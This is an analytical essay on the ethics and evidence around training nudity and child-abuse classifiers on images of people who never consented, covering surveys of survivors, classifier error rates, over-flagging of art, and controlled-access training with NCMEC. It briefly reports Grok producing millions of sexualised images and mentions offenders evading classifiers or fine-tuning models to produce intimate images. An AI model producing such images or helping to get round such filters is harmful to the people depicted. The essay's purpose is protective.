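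Such a clause does not settle the matter, for reasons Benn gives in discussing website terms and conditions. People rarely understand these agreements or have a practical way to refuse them, and she argues that consent works differently for sexual images. A nominated proxy can agree to surgery on an unconscious patient, but not to a sexual encounter on the patient's behalf. She concludes that people arguably cannot consent in advance to every use of sexual images of themselves. In any case, a researcher who scrapes the film is not a party to the contract.

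The performer may also have good reasons to refuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes scraping pornography sites as theft as well as abuse, because sex workers make their living from their content. A classifier doesn't compete with performers the way an image generator does, but platforms may use it to hide or remove performers' lawful work.

A commercial label does not prove that the performer consented. VICE's *‘Frankenstein’s Monster’* investigated a set of thousands of nude photographs that hobbyists were using to generate pornography. The set included pictures from production companies that women had accused of deceiving and coercing them, and one of those companies owed 22 women almost $13 million.

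Someone who posts a nude selfie has chosen to publish it, but only to an audience they had in mind, and they can usually delete it later. Deleting the post doesn't remove a copy from a dataset. Benn argues that moving a picture to a new setting can require fresh consent even if nobody alters it. Her example is a beach photograph placed on a hard-core pornography site. Putting a selfie in a folder of pornography to train a detector is a milder change, since the developer isn't inviting anyone to be aroused by it, but the person might well object.

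It is also difficult to know whether the person who posted an intimate image is the person in it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found 57 conversations in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, but it could not verify those claims. A scraper who collects "self-posted" nudes relies on the word of anonymous accounts.

The person in a leaked private photograph agreed to the picture but not to its publication. Cintaqia and colleagues describe stopping further spread as one of the main difficulties victims face. A researcher who downloads the photograph creates another copy, which the victim doesn't know about and so can't ask anyone to delete.

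Someone photographed by a hidden camera agreed to nothing and has the strongest claim to have every copy destroyed. Prabhu and Birhane found such pictures even in ImageNet, a general image collection. Anyone who defends training detectors on these pictures has to accept that the people already most wronged should give up the most to protect others.

None of this applies to a picture of someone under 18. Benn points out that a parent can't consent on the child's behalf, even though parents can consent to invasive surgery.

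A scraper can gather all of these together. A good argument for using commercial films would therefore not justify using a mixed collection such as NudeNet, unless someone could first separate out the films.

### Public pictures and untraceable people

Many developers think that a picture on the open web is available to anyone. The creator of one project in VICE's investigation admitted some doubts, but said the researcher in him felt that "if it's been published online it's open source and fair game". American universities often act on a similar view. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, a study of 125 image datasets built from public sources, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) note that ethics boards typically do not require review of research on public data.

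Being able to access a picture doesn't give someone permission to use it. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* points out that fair use and open licences deal only with copyright. The copyright often belongs to the photographer, who can't consent for the person in the picture. Availability is an especially weak defence for using a leaked photograph, because publishing it was the original abuse.

People's expectations matter too. Scheuerman and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which most people did not know that researchers used their online data. Once told, people reacted differently depending on the kind of data, the purpose and who was collecting it. In one of these studies, photographers were unhappy to learn that IBM had put their pictures into a facial recognition dataset. Nude pictures would presumably bother people more, but this is a guess, because few researchers have asked people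 about image datasets.

The defence has some force for commercial films. If a hundred thousand people have watched a film that its performer chose to sell, one more copy on a locked server adds very little to her exposure. She can still object to the use, but she can't plausibly claim to have lost much privacy.

Other developers say they would ask if they could, but can't identify the people shown. This is usually true, since a scraped file seldom includes a name. The people shown have just as much trouble finding the dataset. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a website that lets people search six datasets for their own pictures, but only by their username on one photo-sharing service. According to VICE, a woman whose pictures are in a nude dataset would have to find the files, download them and look through thousands of other people's photographs.

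Developers who can't reach the people in the images still don't have their agreement. They also caused much of the difficulty by collecting pictures in a way that separates them from the people they show. They could have recruited willing adults, as researchers do in other fields. Being unable to ask the people pictured is a reason to look for others, and it becomes a serious defence only if no willing group could supply what the classifier needs.

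### Training without anyone looking

A more technical defence is that no human sees the pictures during training, so if the wrong lies in being looked at, training isn't wrong.

This is accurate about the training step, but somebody usually has to check what the scraper collected, label the pictures, and look at the classifier's mistakes. A developer could reduce this work by using existing labels or sorting the pictures with software. The defence is stronger when fewer people look at the pictures, so anyone who makes it should report how many did.

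It also assumes that people can object only to exposure. Honza Červenka, a lawyer who specialises in such cases, told VICE that it was a red herring to say an algorithm had "anonymized" the women in the generated pictures. He was talking about software that makes new sexual images, a much more offensive use than filtering. Still, his point that people can object to what others make from their pictures doesn't depend on anyone recognising them.

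Benn is more cautious about how far the claim extends. She thinks that if an artist took the skin colour for a sexual image from a single pixel of someone's photograph, the link might be too weak to require that person's consent. If no link were too weak, she says, anyone whose pictures helped to train a generator could object when people use it to make pornography. She leaves the exact limit open and does not discuss classifiers.

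One photograph among 700,000 has very little effect on the finished classifier, and many people would support the classifier's purpose. The objection to training on a picture that nobody views or shares is therefore real but fairly weak. Most of what people can reasonably object to happens before and after training, when someone collects the picture, shows it to others and stores it where it might leak.

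### Would victims want their images used?

Few people have asked victims whether they would let their pictures be used to help protect others, though defenders sometimes argue that they gladly would. Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, searched the literature on how police, courts, companies and academics use CSAM, and found no substantial research on what survivors know or think about these uses as a whole.

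Some of the same researchers then surveyed 80 survivors of child sexual abuse in Australia. *‘Held at ransom’*, an article by a member of the team, quotes one survivor who would find it hard to know that the material was circulating, even among "well meaning authorities", but who also thought its use "could help sooo many other children". Another felt that "my soul and my childhood is being held at ransom" for the good of the world. A third pointed out that victims had already lost their agency once, and asked why anyone would use the material before getting consent.

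The figures are just as mixed:

- About 90% wanted to know how others would use the material, and the same share wanted a say in it.
- Three-quarters would have all of it destroyed if they could choose.
- Since complete destruction may be impossible, 80% would agree to its use in technology that finds and removes copies of their own abuse images.
- Among those whose abuse someone had recorded, 70% supported its use by police, courts, researchers or organisations developing technology against such crimes.
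- Only 35% of that group knew that researchers used such material at all.

The 80% figure doesn't necessarily support classifiers, because hash matching can find copies of known images without one. The 70% figure is more relevant, because developing technology against abuse could include training a classifier. But 70% of a group cannot consent for the other 30%, and almost everyone wanted to be asked, so the survey supports giving survivors a choice much more strongly than assuming what they would choose.

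The eighty participants were a small sample of childhood abuse survivors, and they were mostly considering material that police and other institutions already hold. Adults whose ex-partners posted their photographs may feel differently, and so may performers. According to Monash University's *Handle with care*, the project's final report found that survivors distrusted current institutional practices and that keeping and using the material, even for approved purposes such as research and prevention, caused them continuing trauma.

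Survivors' wish to have their images removed can also be a reason to build classifiers. The children's charity Terre des Hommes, in a factsheet promoting detection technology, calls removal from the internet victims' number one demand. But a survivor can want better detection and still refuse to have her own pictures used to build it.

### Evidence of harm

The consent argument doesn't depend on proof that anyone suffered. Benn stresses that people can be wronged without being harmed. But the amount of harm matters a great deal to anyone weighing the practice against the abuse a classifier prevents.

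The best evidence on image-based sexual abuse (IBSA) among adults comes from Umbach and colleagues, who surveyed 16,693 people in ten countries in mid-2023. They asked whether any of five things had happened to respondents since they turned 18.

| What someone did without permission | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Threatened to share a nude or sexual image | 14.5% |
| Photographed or filmed them | 14.2% |
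| Posted, sent or showed an image | 12.3% |
| Stole an image from a device or account | 9.7% |
| Digitally altered an image to make it sexual | 8.0% |

Overall, 22.6% had experienced at least one. Of these people, 61.4% reported some harm from their most significant experience, and 33.4% said it had damaged their mental health. Men and women were about equally likely to be victims, but women were 1.69 times as likely to report harm to their mental health. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners.

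None of the survey's questions was about research. They covered abuse through sharing and closely related acts, so applying the results to training is an inference, and in some respects a weak one. A person betrayed by a partner suffers partly from the betrayal, which a stranger scraping the image doesn't cause. People also suffer when friends, relatives or employers see the picture, which a private training set doesn't cause unless it leaks.

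Some survey answers suggest that harm is often lower when an image stays private. The survey had no "no impact" option, but of the 274 people who wrote in their own answer about harm, 74% said there had been no impact, and some explained that nobody had distributed the pictures. Others suffered just from knowing the pictures could be distributed. One Polish woman was "terrified that the material would be made public to a wider group of people".

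This fear can last for decades among survivors of recorded child abuse. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors*, based on 281 responses, describes continuing trauma from knowing that offenders may be sharing and viewing the recordings. Ballin and colleagues quote a 2005 warning that children might be harmed just as much by knowing that their images are in a police database. If that is right, even a secure collection with a good purpose can hurt the people in it once they learn about it.

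Most people in nudity datasets never learn that their images were used, so training probably causes little distress today. This is a weak defence because it depends on keeping them ignorant. A developer who contacted everyone in a scraped dataset would cause some of them real distress, but would also give them their first chance to object.

The survey is much more relevant to leaks, public releases and printed examples, because these show intimate pictures to strangers, much as other forms of image-based sexual abuse do. A dataset can also cause harm its makers never intended.

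### From filtering images to generating them

The labelled nude pictures that train a classifier can also train an image generator, and once a dataset is public, its makers can't control what others train with it. The finished classifier has a similar weakness, because people can use it to collect sexual pictures instead of excluding them.

There is clear demand for such material. VICE found hobbyists training generators on ready-made collections of nude photographs downloaded from ordinary file-sharing sites. Other hobbyists had compiled these collections for that purpose, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone had diverted a moderation dataset, but a public moderation dataset would suit people building generators well. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that it was a "reasonable assumption" that developers train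 AI on online pornography, although outsiders can rarely prove it for a particular model.

The consequences are worst when the pictures show abused children. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025) reports that people have trained AI models on existing child sexual abuse material, which lets offenders produce new images of children who have already been abused. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* finds that offenders often train models on pictures of real victims. The foundation identified 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the abuse images it recorded that year. If a victim's pictures are used to train a generator, new images of her may keep appearing long after the abuse has ended.

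Adults can suffer from this too. One former performer, whom MIT Technology Review calls Jennifer, found that someone had put another woman's face on her body in an old video. She described "a really terrible feeling, knowing that you are part of somebody else's abuse". Her case involved a face swap, not a training set, but it shows why someone might agree to help build a filter and refuse to help build a generator. If researchers publish the dataset, they can no longer promise that it will be used only for the filter.

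## How much harm do the classifiers prevent?

Defenders of nudity datasets can accept most of the complaints made on behalf of the people shown and still argue that the classifiers protect far more people than the datasets wrong. A classifier can find new images, which hash matching misses, and can check a picture at upload, before anyone else has seen it. It also reduces the time moderators and police officers spend looking at such material. Companies that build image generators can use it to remove sexual pictures from their training data, which protects people nobody has targeted yet. On this view, the harm of including one photograph among hundreds of thousands, seen by a few researchers, seems small compared with these benefits.

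All four benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best evidence concerns children, while most of the people in nudity datasets are adults.

### Finding novel images

A temporary EU law let messaging services scan for CSAM voluntarily, and the most useful figures come from five companies that reported their results. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) compiles those results for 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, suspended 940 EU accounts for sharing CSAM. Two had shared known images and 938 had shared new ones, so hash matching alone would have missed almost every case.

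Yubo is an unusual service, and its figures don't show how many of the 938 a classifier found before a user complained. Its automatic flags were also often wrong. Moderators took no action on 20% of them in 2023 and 13% in 2024, counting new images and grooming together. By comparison, reviewers rejected only 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of children's rights groups, defends these classifiers as trained to tell CSAM from innocent pictures. Yubo's figures suggest they do this well enough to be worth running, but only with human review. Similar evidence came this year from Newsroom America, which reports that reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's new classifier as novel CSAM.

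The Commission also credits voluntary scanning with much larger results, including thousands of children identified and millions of images taken out of circulation. The share of these results due to classifiers is unknown. Most of the images came from Meta, which reported 3.6 million items in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, but the Commission names only Google and Yubo as having reported using classifiers to detect new material. The companies also combined the error figures for their different technologies.

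The evidence that flags lead to rescued children is weaker still. EU countries sent such patchy data that the Commission could not reliably count identified children or convictions. It said the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the law was proportionate, though it saw no sign that the law was disproportionate. *Chat control evaluation report*, a critique by former member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer, calls this a failure to demonstrate effectiveness. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but missing conviction data doesn't show that the scanning protected no one.

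Ordinary nudity datasets contribute to this work only indirectly, mainly through tools that pair a nudity classifier with an age estimator. Defenders who cite Yubo's 938 accounts still have to explain what a new collection of adult nudes would have added.

### Stopping a picture early

A classifier that scans uploads can flag an image before a victim or bystander comes across it. Once a reviewer confirms that an image is previously unknown CSAM, a child-protection body can add the image's fingerprint to a hash list, and other services can then block copies. One early detection might therefore prevent thousands of later viewings, which a count of flagged images wouldn't include.

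We can't tell from the Commission's figures how large this benefit is, because they count items and accounts, not viewers. A platform could measure it by comparing how many people see abusive pictures before removal when the classifier is on with how many see them when the platform relies on reports alone.

Sometimes the best time to intervene is before an image exists. The European Commission notes that text-based tools are particularly relevant for detecting grooming before a child sends an image. Nude photographs do not help train these tools. NCMEC's reports of grooming concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.

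Offenders blocked on one service can also move to another. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how computer scientists study deepfakes, observe that British law against sharing generated intimate images pushed the abuse onto encrypted apps and platforms that ignore the rules. Blocking a picture on a mainstream network still helps the victim a good deal, because her relatives and colleagues are most likely to see it there. But a blocked upload doesn't always mean that nobody ever saw the picture.

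### Sparing moderators and investigators

Rodriguez and colleagues say child-safety classifiers help protect investigators from the mental health risks of viewing traumatic material in bulk. There is good evidence that people who do this kind of work are often unwell. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 content moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression. Nearly 90% had moderated pornographic or explicit material, and about two-thirds had moderated physical or sexual abuse of children.

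The same team interviewed 19 moderators in the United States and compared them with 26 data labellers and technical support workers whose jobs didn't involve distressing content. The moderators had considerably more severe PTSD symptoms and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. Five of the 19 passed the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, but the clinical interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The percentages from the larger survey may therefore overstate how many moderators have the disorder.

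It is less clear that seeing fewer pictures would make moderators healthier. In the larger sample, moderators' daily hours spent on distressing content did not predict the severity of their PTSD or depression. Distress over intrusive memories of the work did, and a poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression. Earlier surveys by other researchers, however, had linked more exposure to more distress.

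The newer result is only weak evidence that exposure doesn't matter. The analysis controlled for distress over intrusive memories, so if long exposure harms people by causing such memories, the result would leave out part of that harm. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, when the worst-affected moderators may already have quit. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few studies have followed moderators over time. Gauthier and colleagues still recommend limiting daily exposure.

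The effect of a classifier also depends on what it replaces. If people would otherwise have to open every picture in a seized collection, software that sorts it first could spare them from seeing most of the pictures. On a platform that previously waited for user reports, a classifier may send moderators more pictures than before. A more precise classifier would send them fewer, which is probably the best reason to expect moderators to benefit from better training data. But somebody has to label the new data, so part of the exposure moves from moderators to annotators.

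### Keeping sexual pictures out of generators

Developers such as Runway say they use classifiers to keep sexual content out of training data, but describing a filter doesn't establish how well it works. There is at least some reason to expect filtering to have an effect. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mentions an early study of DeepNude, a 2019 app for "undressing" people in photographs. The app could not produce nude pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on women.

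Even careful filtering has limits. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could generate CSAM although their training data had been filtered, perhaps because a model can combine what it learned from separate images. A user can also undo the effect of filtering by training an openly released model further. According to Ding and colleagues, people have made tens of thousands of variants of open models for producing nonconsensual intimate images.

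Qiwei and colleagues add that filters only work if the operator of the model wants them to. They cite estimates that users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, for 4.4 million images in one week around the start of 2026, and that more than 3 million of these were sexualised. Nudity classifiers had been on sale for years by then, so a shortage of training photographs can't explain what happened.

Filtering training data is also the task an existing classifier is most likely to do well enough. A developer with billions of pictures can set a very low threshold and throw away many harmless ones without losing much, as LAION did for the stricter edition of its revised dataset. A social network can't delete its users' holiday photographs so freely.

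### What one more dataset adds

Everything so far concerns the total benefit of classifiers, meaning the harm they prevent compared with having none. The harm-reduction argument needs a different quantity. Nobody is proposing to switch off the existing tools, so a new dataset can take credit only for harm that they would have failed to prevent. For abusive images, the first step in calculating this added benefit is simple:

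*extra abusive images caught = abusive images uploaded × (new recall − old recall)*

The two recall figures should come from the same test pictures and the same false positive rate. Otherwise a developer could raise recall just by lowering the threshold, which takes no new photographs.

Better detectors would catch only slightly more plain pornography than existing tools do. Bao and colleagues tested four commercial tools and one free one on a mixture of pornographic and neutral images. The tools' recall ranged from 94.0% to 98.6%, so even a perfect detector would catch only 1.4 more of every hundred pornographic images than the best of them. Their precision varied more, from 67.0% to 93.4%, so reducing false alarms would be more useful.

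But detectors made many errors on a harder test. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, compared their own child-safety filter with several free ones on 1,054 images from the sexual category of a public benchmark. One free detector missed more than 59% of the unsafe images. Their own filter did best among the programs that judged the picture alone. It caught 89% of the unsafe images but wrongly flagged 133 of the 371 safe ones.

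That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but more nude photographs may not help. In 44 of the images, the risk or its absence depended mainly on words in the picture, such as a sexual invitation. Panchal and colleagues dealt with these by adding software that reads the text. Another scraped collection of ordinary nudes would probably improve results little on either test. A developer who wants to claim an added benefit should first find out which pictures the current tools get wrong, then show that new photographs would correct those mistakes.

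For novel CSAM, outsiders can hardly do this calculation. OpenAI's guide for developers lists classifiers from Thorn and Google, and ROOST offers free moderation software that can connect to Google's tool and OpenAI's new one. To get access, organisations must be able to review and report flagged material, which will exclude some small developers. François and colleagues say that a prospective buyer usually can't find out how a classifier works or how much it misses. Nobody can work out how much a new dataset improves a classifier's recall without knowing what the recall was before. The companies could supply that figure without collecting any new images.

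When a developer does publish results, they can support a much more specific case. OpenAI found that its classifier missed far more abuse images tagged as showing Black children, which is a reason to look for better data on that group, but not for a university to download another 100,000 adult nudes.

### An example with 10 million uploads

Suppose a social network receives 10 million pictures a day. Of these, 100,000 show nudity, and 1,000 of the nude pictures are nonconsensual. The network's classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose also that it detects consensual and nonconsensual nudes equally well. Researchers then build a new nudity dataset that raises recall to 97% without changing the false positive rate. These numbers are invented.

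| Pictures per day | Existing classifier | With the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Nude pictures flagged | 95,000 | 97,000 |
| – nonconsensual | 950 | 970 |
| – consensual | 94,050 | 96,030 |
| Pictures without nudity flagged | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Nonconsensual pictures missed | 50 | 30 |

The classifiers flag 950 nonconsensual pictures a day without the new dataset and 970 with it, so the dataset adds only 20. Crediting it with all 970 overstates its contribution almost fiftyfold.

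Twenty a day is still 7,300 a year, and each could be a disaster for the person shown. If the dataset harmed nobody, building it would be an easy decision. Its defenders also have to consider the other 1,980 extra pictures flagged each day, which consenting adults posted. And a flag helps a victim only if the network then acts on her picture. About one in 200 of the 194,000 pictures that the existing classifier flags is nonconsensual, and a reviewer who opens it may see nothing to distinguish it from the rest.

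The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Nonconsensual pictures may be harder to detect than other nudes, for instance because a hidden camera took them in poor light. If the existing classifier caught only 70% of them and a specialised dataset raised that to 85%, the network would flag an extra 150 a day instead of an extra 20. This is the most favourable case for collecting new material, but the developer would probably need similar pictures for training, showing people who never agreed even to be recorded.

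New data could also reduce false alarms. Halving the false positive rate to 0.5% would mean 49,500 fewer harmless pictures flagged each day, and reviewers wouldn't have to open them. That could easily matter more in practice than raising recall by two points, though developers might achieve much of it by training on more pictures that don't show anyone naked.

### The limit that consent is invisible

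A nudity classifier cannot detect whether someone consented to a picture, however much data it is trained on. If a woman posts her own photograph and an ex-partner reposts it a year later without her consent, the two files can be identical. Qiwei and colleagues treat consent and whether a picture is real as separate questions.

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | Pornography made by willing adults | A leaked private picture |
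| Generated picture | An artist's nude self-portrait made with AI | A colleague "undressed" by an app |

A nudity classifier flags all four. On a network that bans all nudity, this does victims no harm, because the network removes their pictures along with everyone else's. On a network that allows adult nudity, the classifier can only flag a large number of pictures for someone to review.

A nudity classifier can also miss abuse. Qiwei and colleagues note that a generated picture can be intimate and nonconsensual without full nudity, and give the example of users who tried to generate pictures of women with their hijabs removed. A classifier trained to find naked bodies is not designed to flag such pictures.

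Consent is irrelevant to whether an image is CSAM, so higher recall in a CSAM classifier doesn't mean flagging more lawful adult pictures. The harm-reduction argument is therefore much stronger for a CSAM classifier than for a general nudity classifier, and its defenders shouldn't cite the benefits of one to justify the training data for the other.

Deepfake detectors, which try to tell generated pictures from real ones, have a related weakness. Most research on detecting and watermarking generated pictures aims to protect viewers from being fooled, but a sexual deepfake harms the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. Forums that trade in sexual deepfakes often label them as fake already. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 highly cited detection and watermarking papers from 2020 to 2025. Thirty-four didn't mention nonconsensual intimate images, five mentioned them in passing,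 and none designed a defence around them.

Detectors can make things worse for victims. If a platform labels generated pictures instead of removing them, an abuser who admits to using AI may be allowed to leave the picture up. If a detector labels a leaked photograph as real, the victim loses the chance to say it was faked. Qiwei and colleagues recommend that platforms use detection internally, as a prompt to hide or check a picture, and never as a public label on suspected abuse.

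The count of 39 papers is less damning than it sounds, because the search terms favoured detection and watermarking. The search could easily have missed a paper on preventing "undressing" that used neither approach. Knowing whether a picture is real can also help some victims. The European Commission reports that police have trouble telling generated abuse images from real ones, which can divert them from children who urgently need help. A detector could help those investigators, even though a public "AI-generated" label would do nothing for a woman whose colleague had used an app to undress her in a photo.

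Qiwei and colleagues also answer the objection that technical protection is hopeless because determined abusers will get around it. They concede that no defence is perfect but argue that friction may stop casual abusers, such as teenagers and ex-partners. Among other things, they suggest making invisible changes to ordinary photographs that disrupt the use of a generator to undress the person shown. These changes are fragile, and simple compression can defeat some of them. But they target the abuse directly, and Qiwei and colleagues call for better defences while also demanding that researchers stop collecting nude images without consent.

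### The cost of flagging lawful pictures

Qiwei and colleagues also make a point in favour of over-flagging. They argue that temporarily restricting a consensual picture is often reversible, whereas failing to act on sexual violence does irreversible harm. This seems right for a single doubtful picture, but it is less convincing as a rule for a whole platform, where the burden of wrongful restrictions falls repeatedly on the same groups.

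Artists are the best-documented example. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three publicly available classifiers, including NudeNet's. An activist group gave them 143 contemporary artworks that social networks had censored, and they took 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt. They counted every artwork as safe.

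| Classifier | Censored artworks flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornographic images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive about nudity, not better at recognising art. Two of the three classifiers were more likely to flag female nudes than male ones. NudeNet's classifier, for example, flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones.

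These results describe older programs, and a platform may use different software or make exceptions for art. Classifiers have improved since, but borderline pictures still seem difficult for them. In a test by Panchal and colleagues this year, the most accurate picture-only program flagged more than a third of the safe images.

A wrong decision can cost sex workers income, because many find customers through accounts that a platform may restrict. Riccio and colleagues excluded sex workers from their study and said the group needs separate research, so their error rates for paintings and art photographs shouldn't be applied to an escort's profile or a performer's advertisement.

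Health educators have a slightly different problem. A photograph that teaches breast self-examination shows a bare breast, so a nudity classifier is correct to flag it. The platform makes a mistake if it then treats the flag as proof that the picture is pornographic. Training the classifier on more nudes would not prevent that mistake, and might make it more frequent by raising recall. The platform would need a rule that permits medical nudity, and a person or other software to read the text around the picture.

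Appeals can undo some of the harm from wrongful removals. Under the EU scanning law, users appealed against Meta's action on about 254,500 items in 2023, and Meta restored around 11,600 of them. In 2024 it restored about 1,800 after 76,900 appeals. Those cases concerned suspected CSAM, so they provide little evidence of how often platforms wrongly remove adult nudity. The figures also leave out people who were wrongly flagged and didn't appeal. Some innocent people may be so frightened by an accusation of sharing child abuse images that they would rather lose the account than contest it. Even when an appeal succeeds, restoring a picture doesn't make up for the business an artist or sex worker lost during the weeks when customers couldn't find her.

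## Can platforms, child-protection bodies or police supply the data instead?

Some organisations already hold the images that classifier developers want. Police seize abuse images as evidence, child-protection bodies receive them in reports, and platforms remove them from users' accounts. In controlled-access training, a developer trains a classifier on such images while they stay under the control of a body allowed to hold them. The developer receives the classifier and test results, but not the images. The developer doesn't have to scrape websites, and, unlike the NudeNet dataset, the images aren't posted for anyone to download.

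The main example is the CSAM classifier that OpenAI built with help from NCMEC and released on November 16, 2026. The partnership shows that the method can work for child abuse images. It is much less clear that it can work for adult nudity, where no organisation has an obviously similar role.

### How controlled-access training works

Partnerships differ in the details, but a typical project would go roughly like this:

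1. The developer finds a custodian, meaning a body that may lawfully hold the images. For CSAM there are few candidates, because possession is a crime for almost everyone else.
2. The custodian selects images from its existing files and checks their labels.
3. The custodian puts the images on a closed computer system that records who uses it.
4. The developer sends in a training program, or a few vetted staff go in and run it.
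5. The developer tests the classifier on other images that the custodian kept out of training.
6. The custodian checks what leaves the system, which should be only the classifier and its scores.

Better labels are probably the biggest technical gain. Someone labelling a scraped photograph has to guess the person's age, whereas investigators in a past criminal case may have identified the child and know the date of birth. Even when they haven't, trained staff may have compared the picture with a legal definition. Mistakes are still likely with unidentified older teenagers. A custodian can ask two people to judge each doubtful image separately and drop those they disagree on, but a test set without the hard cases will make the classifier look better than it is.

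Few new people need to see the pictures, because the training program processes them without displaying them and the custodian's staff have often seen them already. Somebody still has to study the classifier's mistakes, though. Diagnosing these is slower than it would be with scraped nudes, because the developer can't open a missed image and must rely on the custodian to describe it ("poor light, face out of view").

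The finished classifier also needs protection. A trained network can retain traces of the pictures it learned from, and an offender with unlimited access could keep altering an abuse image until the classifier stopped flagging it. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping the classifier on their own servers and vetting the organisations that send it pictures.

### What NCMEC's files gave OpenAI

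OpenAI previously relied on Thorn's classifier to find new abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that American law forbids companies to test AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, and that this makes it harder to check that safety measures work.

A year later, OpenAI had its own classifier and had tested it on real abuse images. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, a partnership with NCMEC let the company train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Newsroom America reports that NCMEC also helped design it. The partnership doesn't fully resolve OpenAI's earlier complaint, which was about attacking image generators and chatbots to see what they would produce. Scoring existing pictures with a classifier is a narrower task than that.

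The OpenAI model card has separate sections on data handling, dataset composition and label definitions. Rodriguez and colleagues call its account of the training and test data "basic details". Most of the 153 research papers on nude images offered less, although the researchers were free to describe their data in full.

The classifier can also do things that a developer could hardly achieve with scraped adult nudes. It separately flags whether a suspected abuse image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier does. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. In most countries, a university group could not lawfully collect AI-generated abuse images to build such a tool. OpenAI notes in its developer guide that NCMEC already maintains a fingerprint list for these images.

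### Why each flag is about twice as likely to be right

OpenAI estimates 48% fewer flags for about as many abusive images, which would nearly double precision. In a hypothetical case where the existing tool flags 1,000 uploads, of which 300 are abusive, the number of flags would fall to 520 and about 300 would still be abusive, so precision would rise from 30% to about 58%.

| | Existing tool | New classifier |
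|---|---|---|
| Uploads flagged | 1,000 | 520 |
| Abusive | 300 | 300 |
| Not abusive | 700 | 220 |
| Precision | 30% | 58% |

The new classifier's precision is about 1.9 times as high (1 ÷ 0.52), because it makes the same number of correct flags but only 52% as many flags in total. The starting figure of 300 doesn't affect that ratio.

The estimate also implies that at least 48% or so of the older tool's flags were wrong. If the new classifier finds the same abusive images with 520 flags, there can be at most 520 of them, which is about 52% of the number the older tool flagged. Each wrong flag was on somebody's lawful picture, which a reviewer may have had to open.

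However, the comparison doesn't show the recall of either tool. People can count the abusive images among those a classifier flags, but nobody reviews all the millions of uploads it lets through. The estimate would look the same whether each tool found 90% of the abuse or 50%. OpenAI could measure recall only on a test set in which it already knew which images were abusive, so it needed NCMEC's images for testing as well as training.

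Results from early partners can't fill this gap. The 72% confirmation rate at fal covered only high-confidence flags. At another partner, invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a ban depends on a company's rules as well as the picture. The two figures measure different things on different services, so they don't give a range for the classifier's precision.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the data, because OpenAI may have used a better network or chosen a better threshold. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same program twice, once on NCMEC's images and once on substitutes, and test both versions on the same held-out cases. The result would help anyone deciding whether real images are necessary, and OpenAI and NCMEC are unusually well placed to produce it.

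### Which children the classifier misses

The classifier's recall was 61.3% on abuse images tagged as showing Black children, so it missed 387 of every 1,000, compared with 97 to 155 for the other racial groups OpenAI reported. It was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child.

An overall score can hide a gap like this from a buyer. If one test image in ten showed a Black child and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its total recall would still be 85%.

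Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that publishing the figures advances child safety. They credited OpenAI with making the gap visible and said it should be expected to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also cautioned that the gap will appear in practice only if the test set resembles real abuse images, and that American racial categories don't measure physical features such as skin tone. A better test might group the images by skin tone and lighting, which would help show which conditions make the program less accurate.

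ROOST notes that the model card also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children, who are least able to tell anyone what is happening to them. OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier on video.

Controlled access made it possible to measure these failures, but it may also have contributed to them. A custodian's files contain only abuse that somebody found and reported. If earlier tools were also worse at finding images of Black children, those images will be underrepresented, and a classifier trained on the files may have the same weakness. This is a conjecture, but NCMEC could check it by comparing images that software found with images from victims' reports or police searches.

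A developer in this position can't simply collect more pictures of the missing group. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI relies on third-party datasets, so closing the gap depends partly on the organisations that supply them. Other custodians may hold more of the images NCMEC lacks. Lowering the detector's threshold would also help, but it would produce more false flags.

### Who can check the results

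When a custodian controls the dataset, hardly anyone else can check the published model card against the data. Outside researchers can't sample the images for wrong labels, count the duplicates or check whether the test cases were unusually easy, so they have to trust the custodian. C3P could find abuse material in NudeNet because that dataset was public.

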